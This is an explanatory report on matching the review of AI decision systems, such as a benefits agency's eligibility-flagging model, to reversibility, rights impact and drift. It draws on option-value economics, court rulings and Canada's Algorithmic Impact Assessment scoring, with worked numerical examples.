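# Matching the review of AI systems to reversibility, rights impact and drift

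## What is being scaled, and to what

Public agencies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit, a loan or a visa, or to prepare those decisions for an official to sign. They also review these systems, which takes money and staff time, so rules and guidelines call for more review where a wrong decision could do more harm. Three things influence how much review a system needs: how far its decisions can be undone, whether they affect people's legal rights, and whether the system gets worse after it goes into use.

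An imaginary benefits agency receives 1,000 claims a week. A machine-learning model, a program that has learned patterns from past claims, scores each new claim by how likely the claimant is to be ineligible. It flags high-scoring claims for refusal. A caseworker looks at each flagged claim and either sends the refusal letter or overrides the flag. Unflagged claims go straight to payment.

### Review, human oversight and monitoring

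Review is any check of an AI system by people with the power to approve, change or stop it. The agency's first review comes before launch, when a committee reads the test results, asks what happens to a claimant the model wrongly flags, and approves the system or sends it back. Later reviews follow a review trigger, an event that requires the agency to check the system again, such as a fixed date, a new version of the model or an alarm.

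Human oversight is a person's power to check, override or halt a system's individual decisions or the system itself. The caseworker has this power over each flag. A manager has it over the whole system if she can switch the system off without first asking the supplier. A person's presence alone may not be enough. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation refers to decisions based solely on automated processing. The consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) explains these as decisions without *meaningful* human intervention. On that reading, a decision may still legally count as automated if the caseworker signs every flag without reading it.

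Monitoring means measuring a system repeatedly after it has gone into use. Each week the agency might count the flags, compare this month's claimants with those in the training data, and check a sample of decisions against the facts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, explains that tests before launch cannot replace monitoring because they mostly take place in controlled settings, which lack the variety of real use. Monitoring does not stop anything by itself, so if the number of flags doubles in a week, somebody has to receive the alarm and have the power to act on it.

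### Cancelling a decision and repairing a harm

Reversibility is how fully and how quickly anyone can undo the effects of a decision for the person affected, and how much money and effort that takes. An agency can cancel a benefit refusal in a minute by changing one field in a database. But if the claimant waited five months for the correction, fell behind on her rent and lost her flat, the back payment will not restore the flat. The refusal was not fully reversible for her, even though the agency could formally reverse it.

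The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is non-binding guidance on assessing how AI systems affect human rights. It defines reversibility as how far people can return to their earlier situation or an equivalent one, not whether the decision can be changed on paper. Reversibility is one of three parts of severity, alongside scale (how serious the harm is) and scope (how many people it reaches and for how long). The guidance adds that some groups need more effort than others to recover from the same harm, and that delay can make a harm less reversible. A claimant with savings can withstand a wrong refusal that would ruin a claimant without any. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab makes a similar distinction between an appeal, which corrects the decision, and a remedy, which addresses its wider consequences.

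US disability benefits show what can happen between a refusal and its correction. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2020), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, covered about 9 million applicants who appealed between fiscal years 2008 and 2019. Most waited more than a year for a final decision, and the median wait reached 839 days for claims from fiscal year 2015. Of the 9 million, 109,725, or 1.2%, died while waiting. About 48,000 of the 3.6 million who appealed from 2014 to 2019 filed for bankruptcy before receiving a decision. These figures don't measure the harm caused by refusals, since some applicants were presumably not entitled to benefits and GAO warns that the deaths and bankruptcies may have been unrelated to the claimed disability. But any later approval came too late to restore anything to the applicants who died.

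Rights impact is the effect of a decision on a person's legal rights, entitlements or freedoms. A claimant who meets the conditions for a benefit is legally entitled to it, so a wrong refusal denies her something the law gives her. A model that sorts a benefits agency's incoming post has little rights impact, unless it misroutes an appeal and the deadline passes before the mistake is found. The terminology is loose. *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) lists "risk to", "impact on" and "harm to" fundamental rights, along with "non-material damages", as terms for similar things.

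A decision's impact on rights can vary independently of its reversibility. A wrong refusal that the caseworker corrects the same afternoon affects a right but does almost no lasting harm. If the agency deletes the only copy of its old office floor plans, the loss is permanent but nobody's rights suffer. Lawmakers turn judgements of this kind into an impact level, the tier a rule assigns to a system to determine what review it must have. Canada works out the level from a scored questionnaire, while the United States and the European Union rely on lists of categories.

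### Three forms of drift

Drift is change over time in a system's inputs, in the outcomes it predicts or in the relationship between them, and it may worsen the system's performance. Here, x is what the agency knows about a claim (earnings, work history, household), and y is the label, the true outcome of the case, in this example whether the claimant really is ineligible. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three forms of drift and illustrates them with medical examples, which have equivalents at the benefits agency.

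In covariate shift, the inputs change, but the chance of ineligibility for any given claim, p(y | x), stays the same. Say a delivery company lays off several thousand riders. Claims with irregular earnings from four different apps, once rare, become common. A rider with a given record is as likely to be eligible as before, but the model learned from very few such records, so its predictions for them are poor.

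In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but eligible claims look the same as before, and so do ineligible ones. In a recession, for example, many more people with eligible claims apply, and the share of ineligible claims falls from 20% to 10%. If the model flags 80% of ineligible claims and 7% of eligible ones throughout, it raises 216 flags a week before the recession, of which 160 are correct (74%), and 143 a week during it, of which 80 are correct (56%). A caseworker who has learned to expect three in four flags to be correct now gets flags that are wrong nearly half the time, even though the model and its error rates haven't changed.

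In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcome changes. For example, Parliament might raise the amount that a claimant may earn. New claims would look the same as before, but some that the old law ruled out would now qualify, and the model would keep flagging them.

Authors use different names for these shifts, which causes confusion. According to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), covariate shift is also called "population drift", and label shift is also called "prior probability shift" or "target shift". In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers and industry articles, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) use "label drift" for a change in the model's own predictions, which is different from label shift. The pure forms are also simplifications. Naveed and colleagues write that label drift rarely occurs alone, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited*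 reports criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are too narrow as assumptions for common tasks. The recession in the example, for instance, would probably bring in laid-off riders too.

The distinction matters because each form of drift takes different data to detect. The agency has x for every claim on the day it arrives, so it can immediately compare this month's claims with last year's. Concept drift shows only in y, and Naveed and colleagues note that true labels are often unavailable in live use, so teams measure changes in inputs and predictions instead. Those measures would detect the riders but miss the new earnings limit. The agency will hear about a change in the law, but nobody will tell it when a popular payroll program starts recording overtime a month late, which changes what the same figures on a claim mean.

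### Errors that fall on one group

Group bias is a systematic difference between groups of people in a system's errors or outcomes. The model can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a flag on an eligible claimant, and a false negative is an ineligible claimant who gets no flag. Here is one week's work, before any caseworker steps in, for two groups of claimants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
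| Claims | 800 | 200 |
| Eligible claimants | 640 | 160 |
| False positives | 32 | 24 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 15% |
| Ineligible claimants | 160 | 40 |
| False negatives | 32 | 8 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| All flags | 160 | 56 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 57% |

The model is right on 904 of the 1,000 claims, but it is three times as likely to flag an eligible person in group B as one in group A. The fairness gap, the difference between two groups on a chosen measure, is ten percentage points for the false positive rate and zero for the false negative rate. Dolin and colleagues warn that average performance can hide a decline in a subgroup. With the figures in the table, doubling group B's false positive rate to 30% would lower overall accuracy only from 90.4% to 88%.

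Calibration is a different property. A model is calibrated if its scores match outcomes, so about 80 in 100 of the claims it scores at 80% turn out to be ineligible. Suppose every flagged claim has a score of 80%. The scores are then calibrated for group A, where 128 of 160 flags are correct, but much too high for group B, where 32 of 56 are.

Repairing the calibration need not equalise the errors. Imagine that 80 of group B's 200 claims are ineligible instead of 40, and that the model flags 64 of those and 16 eligible ones. Now 80% of the flags are correct in both groups, and both have a false negative rate of 20%. The false positive rate in group B is still 16 out of 120, or 13%, against 5% in group A. The arithmetic leaves no way round this. If p is the share of ineligible claims and c the share of flags that are correct, then

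false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − c)/c × (1 − false negative rate).

If the share of flags that are correct (c) and the false negative rate are the same across groups, but the share of people who are ineligible (p) differs, then the false positive rate must differ too. The agency therefore has to choose which gap it cares about most. It also has to expect fairness drift, a change in a fairness gap after launch, even if it never alters the model. For example, if ineligibility becomes rarer in group B alone, as in label shift, the group's error rates stay the same but a smaller share of its flags are correct.

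### Labels that arrive late or never

Filling in the table was easy because the agency is invented. A real agency has to find out who was eligible, and that takes time. In the United Kingdom, a claimant who disputes a decision on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, can ask for a reconsideration. The median time to clear one was 87 days in October 2025 and 79 days in January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). At 1,000 claims a week, the invented agency would handle another 11,000 claims before a typical reconsideration was cleared. Sometimes an agency has the answers in its case files but no quick way to count them. When Social Security Scotland was asked how many applications for a disability benefit it had first refused and later awarded, it replied that staff would have to check every case by hand (*Adult Disability Payment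 (ADP) application award statistics*, 2026).

Many refused claimants give up, so their cases never produce a label. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* (2026) shows that tribunals overturned 3% of initial decisions at a hearing. This is not the error rate, because only 34% of completed reconsiderations of initial decisions led to an appeal, and in 19% of those appeals the department changed its decision before a hearing. A claimant who gives up may have had no case, or may have been too exhausted to pursue a good one.

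Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the outcome is visible only for people who receive a favourable decision. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a fairness gap of zero among accepted people does not guarantee a gap of zero in the whole population. For one common measure, the share of qualified people who are accepted, the gap among accepted people is always zero, whatever the gap in the whole population. The table shows why. If caseworkers follow every flag, 95% of eligible claimants in group A and 85% in group B get their money. Among the people the agency paid, the figure is 100% for both groups.

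Having a second model guess the missing labels is an obvious repair, but it introduces a new error. Valdrighi and colleagues show that this error equals, for each group, the refusal rate times the average mistake on refused members. Suppose the second model assumes that 20% of refused claimants were eligible, which is right for group A, but the true figure for group B is 43%. If the agency refuses 28% of group B, it underestimates the share of eligible people in that group, at 73.6% instead of 80%.

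The sounder remedy is to investigate, as American unemployment insurance has done since August 2001 for reasons unrelated to AI. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, each state draws a random sample of its denied claims every week, and investigators rebuild each sampled case from verified information. O'Rourke (2025) reports from these data in *Workers Denied* that between 9% and 19% of denials over ten years were improper.

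The method has limits. Investigators examine only the state's reason for refusing a claim, and in the 2024 data they investigated more than half of the cases about insufficient past earnings without interviewing the claimant. The samples are also small, at 150 cases a year for each of three types of denial in each state. If the invented agency investigated 450 refusals a year, about 117 would concern group B. That is about two a week, which is enough for a yearly estimate but very little help in noticing that something went wrong last month.

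### What the agency can know before launch

The committee that approves the system can judge its reversibility and rights impact from the start. It can read the statute, measure how long appeals take and ask claimants how a refusal affected them. Those answers go out of date, since a growing backlog makes every wrong refusal harder to repair. The Council of Europe guidance therefore calls for organisations to repeat the assessment throughout a system's life.

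The committee has no comparable information about drift. Its members can list changes that seem likely, but they cannot know in March which group's error rate will rise in October, and test data from past claims will not show it. An impact level set at launch can therefore reflect how much a wrong refusal would harm a claimant and which rights it would affect, but not how often the model will wrongly refuse claims a year later, or in which group. The agency can learn that only by measuring, and it may have to collect the labels for refused claimants itself.

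## Theory: why irreversible and rights-affecting decisions call for more review

The committee cannot decide how much review to fund just from knowing that a wrong refusal is hard to undo or takes away a legal entitlement. Economists, judges and the United Nations worked on versions of this problem long before public agencies used machine learning, and the economists' work began with forests.

### The value of waiting

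A landowner who leaves her forest standing this year can still clear it next year, but if she clears it now, she can't restore it next year. She knows roughly what crops on the cleared land would earn. She doesn't yet know what the standing forest is worth, though she may learn this from research. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper that year, analysed such choices. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, summarise what the two papers established. If the benefits are uncertain, the act is irreversible and the decision-maker can expect to learn more, it can be better to delay even when waiting has drawbacks.

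Economists call the gain from waiting "option value", or "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from other ideas with the same name. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the best choice that commits the decision-maker today.

The imaginary benefits agency can put figures on this. Suppose it also re-checks people it already pays. The model flags a woman who receives £1,000 a month, and 80% of such flags are correct. In a month's time her employer's records will settle whether she is eligible. Each month's payment to an ineligible person is a loss of £1,000. If the agency wrongly stops her money, she loses her flat, a loss of £6,000 that no back payment repairs. Over two months, the agency's choices look like this:

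| Choice | Loss if she is ineligible (80%) | Loss if she is eligible (20%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop paying now | £0 | £6,000 | £1,200 |
| Pay for both months | £2,000 | £0 | £1,600 |
| Pay for one month, then follow the records | £1,000 | £0 | £800 |

An agency that considers only the first two rows would stop the payment. Waiting for the records costs £400 less than stopping it now, and this saving is the option value.

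The gain from waiting depends on whether the harm is irreversible and whether the agency learns anything in the meantime. If back pay could repair everything except £100 of worry and overdraft fees, stopping now and correcting any mistake a month later would have an expected loss of £20, so the agency should stop at once. If the records never arrive, the agency spends an expected £800 on the first month and then faces the same choice with no new information. The OECD makes the general point that delay gains nothing where it cannot reduce ignorance. A caseworker who signs every flag without reading it therefore delays the decision without adding option value.

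Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, shows that the extra amount an irreversible act must earn to be worth doing now equals the expected loss from cases where the decision-maker would later want to reverse it but could not. Stopping the woman's payment a month early saves an expected £800 (80% of £1,000) but risks an expected loss of £1,200 (20% of £6,000), so the agency should wait. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives a similar rule for businesses, which should invest only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

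With these figures, the agency should stop paying at once if the lasting harm were below £4,000, or if more than about 86% of flags were correct. In group B of the earlier table, only 57% of flags are correct. Stopping payment at once would save £571 and risk £2,571, so a flag on someone in group B deserves more checking than one on someone in group A.

The 1974 result covers all-or-nothing choices, such as stopping a payment. The agency can often launch a system by degrees, for example by starting with 5% of claims. The economist Larry Epstein argued in 1980 that the case for holding back can fail for choices of this kind. Narain and colleagues reply that the case holds widely, and that the two genuine exceptions they examine are special and probably unimportant in practice.

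Estimates of the size of option value are few and vary widely. The OECD reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, respondents valued the chance to learn more over a year at more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Neither estimate transfers to a benefits agency, but the Costa Rican result suggests putting effort into basic valuation questions. The result of the worked example depends almost entirely on the £6,000, and an agency that has never estimated what a wrong refusal costs people cannot do the calculation.

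### Weighing a safeguard against its cost

American judges faced the same problem in a dispute over disability benefits. In 1972 a state agency concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled. He could object in writing before his payments stopped, but he could get a hearing only afterwards, and the whole process took more than a year. Eldridge sued to get a hearing before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court had given welfare recipients that right in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

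Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote the Court's opinion and listed what a judge must weigh:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure takes it away by mistake, and the probable value of any added safeguard;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguard would require.

Powell put no numbers on these factors, but they fit a simple inequality. A safeguard is worth adding if the harm of an error, multiplied by the reduction in the chance of error, exceeds the safeguard's cost. Suppose a second caseworker reviews each flagged claim for £40 and cuts the share wrongly refused from 20% to 15%. The review is worth adding if a wrong refusal does more than £800 of harm. If the second caseworker just copies the first, the review prevents no errors and isn't worth £40 however severe the harm. *AI and Human Oversight*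 (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) cites Ben Green's argument that people cannot do the checking that oversight policies expect of them, and that such policies make faulty algorithms look legitimate. If Green is right, severe harm is a reason to look for a different kind of safeguard, because another human check would achieve little.

Eldridge lost, which shows that the test can justify less review as well as more. Powell reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need, and that doctors' reports are easier to judge on paper than a witness's honesty. He added that the cost of extra hearings may in the end "come out of the pockets of the deserving".

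Powell was also inconsistent about reversibility. When deciding whether the Court could hear the case, he accepted that Eldridge had at least a plausible claim that back payments would not make up for his loss. When weighing the interests, he described the loss as an interruption of income, with full back payment if Eldridge won, though he conceded that the hardship might be significant. In dissent, Justice Brennan pointed to indications that Eldridge had already lost his home to foreclosure and that the family's furniture had been repossessed, leaving them to sleep in one bed.

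The majority's approach left little room for such facts, because Powell held that the risk of error in typical cases, rather than in rare exceptions, should shape procedure. That rule is reasonable for a programme that paid about 3.7 million people in fiscal year 1974. The same rule would also allow a model that performs well on average but badly for group B.

The parties disagreed about how often the agency was wrong, citing reversal rates from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of appealed reconsiderations. Powell considered the numbers relevant but not decisive, since claimants could submit new evidence at any stage and doctors carried out fresh examinations in 30% to 40% of appealed cases. A reversal therefore did not prove that the first official had misjudged the original file. An agency that evaluates its model by counting overturned refusals has the same problem, because some reversals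 may rest on evidence the model was not given.

### More procedure for more important decisions

Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen, had lived in Canada since 1981, worked illegally as a live-in domestic worker for 11 years and had four children there. In 1994 an immigration officer refused her request to apply for permanent residence without leaving the country, and his letter gave no reasons. L'Heureux-Dubé (1999) wrote the main judgment in *Baker v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)*, in which the Supreme Court of Canada allowed her appeal.

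Canadian officials owe a duty of fairness whenever an administrative decision affects a person's rights, privileges or interests. How much procedure that duty requires depends, she wrote, on five considerations, and the list is not exhaustive:

1. how closely the decision resembles a court's;
2. the statute behind it, with more protection where there is no appeal or the decision is final;
3. how important the decision is to the people it affects;
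4. what procedure the person could legitimately expect;
5. the procedure the agency itself has chosen.

Reversibility and rights impact are therefore separate factors on the list. A decision that nobody can appeal may call for more care even if it is unimportant, and an important decision calls for care even if it can be appealed. Cost is not a separate factor, as it is in Powell's test, although L'Heureux-Dubé asked courts to give weight to an agency's institutional constraints. Canada applies a similar idea to whole automated decision systems by scoring them and assigning impact levels.

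### Severity in human rights guidance

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights extend the reasoning from governments to companies. Under Principle 14, reproduced in Shift's *Pillar 2*, every company must respect human rights, but how it does so may vary with factors such as its size and the severity of its impacts. The criteria for severity are scale, scope and "irremediable character", which closely match the three parts of severity in the Council of Europe guidance.

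According to the commentary to the principle, small companies can also have severe impacts, which then require corresponding measures. A 12-person software firm that supplies the flagging model to six benefits agencies would be in that position, so its size would not excuse inadequate testing.

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) recommends that businesses judge risks by both severity and likelihood, and act on the most significant ones first. Kandikatla and Radeljić use the level of risk to choose a form of human oversight. They want a person to take part in decisions when the risk is high or medium, but would let a low-risk system run by itself while a person watches and steps in if something looks wrong.

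### Harm that builds up until someone notices

All these arguments take the error rate as something a reviewer can estimate when the decision is made. After launch it can change. A hearing may correct one claimant's case, but it won't tell the agency that the model has started to misjudge thousands of others. Until someone notices the drift and fixes it, the extra harm grows with time:

lasting harms = cases per week × rise in error rate × weeks until detection × share that cannot be repaired.

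Suppose a better model than the earlier one handles 1,000 cases a week with 2% errors, and the rate then jumps to 5%. That makes 30 extra errors a week. If the jump is equally likely to come at any time between two checks, and the next check always finds it, the average wait is half the time between checks. Assume that a tenth of the errors cannot be repaired:

| Time between checks | Average wait | Extra errors | Cannot be repaired |
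|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 26 weeks | 780 | 78 |
| Three months | 6.5 weeks | 195 | about 20 |
| One month | 2.2 weeks | 65 | 6 or 7 |
| One week | half a week | 15 | 1 or 2 |

Real checks take longer than this to find a change. A check that finds the change only half the time has an average wait of one and a half intervals, which raises the monthly figure from 65 extra errors to 195. The chance of finding a change depends on the alarm settings. Late labels also add to the wait. If true outcomes arrive 12 weeks late, roughly the median time for the British reconsiderations mentioned earlier, every row gains 360 extra errors. A yearly check then leaves 1,140 extra errors and a monthly check 425, which is less than three times as many, compared with 12 times as many before. Moving from monthly to weekly checks would prevent another 50 errors, while getting the labels six weeks sooner would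 prevent 180.

The share of harm that cannot be repaired grows over time, because a wrong refusal becomes harder to undo the longer it stands. Earlier detection therefore reduces lasting harm in two ways, by preventing later errors and by making past ones easier to correct.

The same reasoning gives an answer to how often the agency should check. Let a check cost c, let harmful changes begin at an average rate of λ per week, and let each week of undetected change do lasting damage worth h. If the agency checks every T weeks, it spends c/T a week on checks and loses about λhT/2 a week to changes it has not yet found. The total is lowest when

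T = √(2c / λh).

Suppose a check costs £2,000 and one harmful change begins each year, causing three errors a week that each do £6,000 of lasting damage. The best interval between checks is then 3.4 weeks. If the lasting damage were a tenth as large, the best interval would be about 11 weeks. A system that does a tenth of the harm therefore needs about a third as many checks, because the best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the harm. The weakness of this calculation is that the agency can only guess λ, the rate at which harmful changes begin, when the system launches.

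### When delay does the harm

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected to precautionary rules, arguing that refusing to act can also be irreversible. The OECD gives climate policy as an example. Governments may be unable to recover money spent on cutting emissions, but waiting for better science may do irreversible damage to the climate.

Benefits agencies have the same problem. Waiting was the less harmful choice for the woman in the worked example because she was already being paid. A new claimant has to live without the money while waiting for a review, and some of the American disability applicants in the GAO study died waiting. Delaying a whole system for review can also do harm. If an old paper process wrongly refuses 60 people a week and a new model would wrongly refuse 50, each month of review before launch means about 43 more people are wrongly refused. Kandikatla and Radeljić,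 who favour human oversight, concede that it causes delays and may be a hindrance in a medical emergency.

Sunstein's objection rules out "when in doubt, wait" as a general policy. The option-value calculation still holds, because its table includes the losses from delay. It favours the choice that leaves the most room to change course, which sometimes means acting. The agency could pay new claimants provisionally while it checks them, or launch the model on a small share of claims. Provisional payment isn't fully reversible either. Powell doubted that the government would in practice recover much of the money it paid to ineligible people, so the worked example counts those payments as lost.

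### Small harms in large numbers

Reviewers who focus on irreversible harm can also overlook small, reversible harms that add up to a large total. Suppose the model wrongly flags 200 people a week, the agency clears each of them within days, and each spends £20 on phone calls and bus fares. Over a year that comes to £208,000, about as much as 35 lost flats at £6,000 each. An impact level based only on the worst possible harm to one person would put this system near the bottom.

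The UN criterion of scope and the number of cases per week in the drift formula each answer part of the objection, but neither deals with small harms that fall repeatedly on the same person. If the benefits agency, the housing office and the tax office each wrongly flag a woman in the same month and correct the mistake within a week, each will record a minor error, quickly repaired, even though she may have missed her rent. Somebody would have to count errors per person across all three offices to see the combined harm.

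Adding up bus fares until they equal a lost home is questionable, because 10,400 people with a small nuisance are not obviously as badly off as 35 people without a home.

### Risk-based and rights-based regulation

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, meaning that a government may not override them merely because doing so would benefit everyone else a little. On this view, it is a mistake to weigh a claimant's entitlement against the cost of a second caseworker, because the law grants the benefit to everyone who meets the conditions, whatever it costs to check who does.

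The disagreement carries over into regulation. Under a risk-based rule, the amount of review depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, so a low-risk system gets little. Under a rights-based rule, everyone affected gets certain protections, such as reasons for the decision and a chance to contest it, whatever the system's risk score. Supporters of rights-based rules also distrust risk scores, because an organisation that assesses its own system has a motive to rate the risk low.

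European law both grants rights and aims to reduce risks to them. The General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals rights concerning automated decisions. Under the article of the EU's AI Act that Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, human oversight aims to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". Someone who agrees with Dworkin would object that this wording makes a rights violation sound like a probability to keep low.

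The main reply is Powell's remark about the deserving. The invented agency has 216 flags a week before any caseworker steps in. A half-day hearing for each would occupy about 22 officers full time, and if the agency could not hire them, people with strong claims would wait behind everyone else. Not all campaigners reject ranking by risk, either. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* criticises the guidance for failing to identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment, but credits it with applying the OECD's risk-based approach to AI.

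L'Heureux-Dubé's judgment suggests a way to combine the arguments from cost and from rights. The duty of fairness applies to every decision that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests, but what it requires varies. Similarly, under the UN principles every company must respect human rights, though the means may differ. Regulators can therefore set a minimum that applies regardless of cost and scale review above it. They would still disagree about the minimum, for instance whether it includes a human decision-maker or only written reasons.

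The case for scaling review by risk is strongest when an agency is looking for unknown errors, because it can't afford to look everywhere, and much weaker once it has found them. If an agency learns that its model now wrongly flags 30% of eligible people in group B, up from 15%, it knows it is denying people what they are legally entitled to, and the cost of correcting those decisions is a poor reason to let them stand.

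## The rules as written: Canada's scored impact levels

Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, Canada's federal government requires a minimum amount of review for every system that makes or supports decisions about people, and more for systems that score higher on a questionnaire. Federal departments must complete this questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they launch such a system. The points are added up to place the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines how many outside experts must examine the system, whether a human must make the final decision and who must approve the launch.

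The directive comes from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, and the board's Secretariat maintains the questionnaire. Officials began drafting the directive in October 2017 and launched it in March 2019, and new systems had to comply from April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The government amended it in 2021, in 2023 and on 24 June 2025. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make older systems comply, according to Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*.

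The directive covers decisions that affect "legal rights, privileges or interests", nearly the same words that L'Heureux-Dubé used for the duty of fairness in *Baker*. A decision must therefore affect one of these before the directive applies and rights impact is scored. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) explains that the directive also covers systems that only produce a score or a recommendation for an official. If the invented benefits agency were a Canadian department, its flagging model would be covered even though a caseworker signs every refusal.

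### From answers to a level

Departments answer 65 risk questions in six areas. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official guide to the questionnaire, gives the maximum score for each area:

| Area | Examples of topics | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Public scrutiny, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | Who built it, what it can do | 9 | 17 |
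| Algorithm | Secrecy, whether it is hard to explain | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | Field, such as benefits or immigration | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Rights, health, income, reversibility, duration | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, number of sources | 16 | 55 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 |

Each answer has a fixed weight. In the Government of Canada's published code, each answer's label includes its weight, so "item1-3" is the first option and is worth three points. The sum of the selected answers' weights is the raw impact score. A score of up to 25% of the maximum means Level I, 26% to 50% Level II, 51% to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

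Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation: whom the department consulted, and what it does about data quality, fair procedure and privacy. A department that earns at least 80% of these points (62 or more) deducts 15% from its raw score.

Suppose the benefits agency's model has a raw score of 90. That is 53% of 169, so the model is at Level III. If the agency has 62 mitigation points, the score drops by 13.5 to 76.5, or 45%, and the model is at Level II. With 61 mitigation points, the agency would get no deduction.

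The same deduction lowers raw scores of 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II, and raw scores of 129 to 149 from Level IV to Level III. A department that earns the deduction reaches Level IV only if its raw score is at least about 90% of the maximum. Consultation accounts for 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could earn the deduction without consulting anyone if it scored nearly full marks on everything else.

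### What changes between levels

Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) is the draft that the Secretariat published for comment before the 2025 amendment. It has these requirements:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
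| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | Human must decide | Human must decide |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |
| Staff training | Basic | Basic | Technical, recurring | Technical, recurring |

The adopted directive numbers several subsections differently from the draft, so its wording may also differ in places. The rows on the final decision and on approval at Levels III and IV are the safest to rely on, because the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already contained the same requirements.

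For the benefits agency, the deduction means a caseworker no longer has to decide each claim. At 53%, a human must make every final decision, and the deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, must approve the system. At 45%, the model may refuse claims by itself if staff check its quality and can override it, and the assistant deputy minister, who is less senior, can approve the system. Both levels require peer review by at least one expert.

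### Whether mitigation lowers the level

One sentence in the official guide appears to contradict the deduction. It says that implementing the measures a level requires, such as peer review, "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project"; only a new assessment can change the level.

The two rules apply at different times. The deduction depends on the mitigation answers a department gives in the questionnaire, which the published code combines with the raw score to produce the level. The other rule applies after the level is set, so a department that comes out at Level III and then hires its peer reviewer is still at Level III.

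The guide tells departments to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives many questions two forms, "Will you" for the design phase and "Have you" for the second assessment. A department can therefore get credit for its plans at first, but must later report what it did.

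A department whose system is rated Level III might add safeguards because of that rating, earn more mitigation points when it reassesses the system and drop to Level II, where a human no longer has to make the decision. In one published assessment, the department earned two points for letting staff override the system. Such points can help a department reach the deduction that makes human decisions optional.

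The deduction usefully gives departments a reason to build safeguards early, but it takes 15% off the whole score, including the points for irreversible harm. Audit trails and privacy controls may well make errors rarer or easier to trace, without making a harm such as the loss of a home any more reversible.

### What the 2025 amendment changed

The 2023 version described the levels by how serious a decision's effects were, with a separate sentence on reversibility. Effects were "reversible and brief" at Level I, "likely reversible and short-term" at Level II, difficult to reverse and ongoing at Level III, and "irreversible and perpetual" at Level IV. The 2024 draft describes seriousness and reversibility together. A Level III decision, for example, will likely have "high, difficult to reverse and potentially ongoing impacts" on rights, health or other interests. The draft also adds descriptions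 of the risk from the system's context and data.

The Secretariat said it changed the description to reflect the areas of the questionnaire more accurately. Readers of the 2023 description might have thought the level measured how bad and how permanent the harm could be. The new description makes clear that the type of technology and the sensitivity of the data also count. Neither version has an obvious place for a decision that is serious but quickly corrected, or for one that is minor but permanent.

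The change to peer review was more substantial. Under the 2023 rules, a department could publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed removing that option because a journal's reviewers were unlikely to cover the technical and ethical questions the directive is meant to address. It also proposed that the experts examine the impact assessment, which would let an outsider challenge a low score. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends including people from affected groups in consultations on the review at Levels II to IV, where possible.

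The draft requires a plain-language notice and an assistant deputy minister's approval for all Level I and Level II systems. Previously, Level I systems needed no public notice, and neither level required formal approval.

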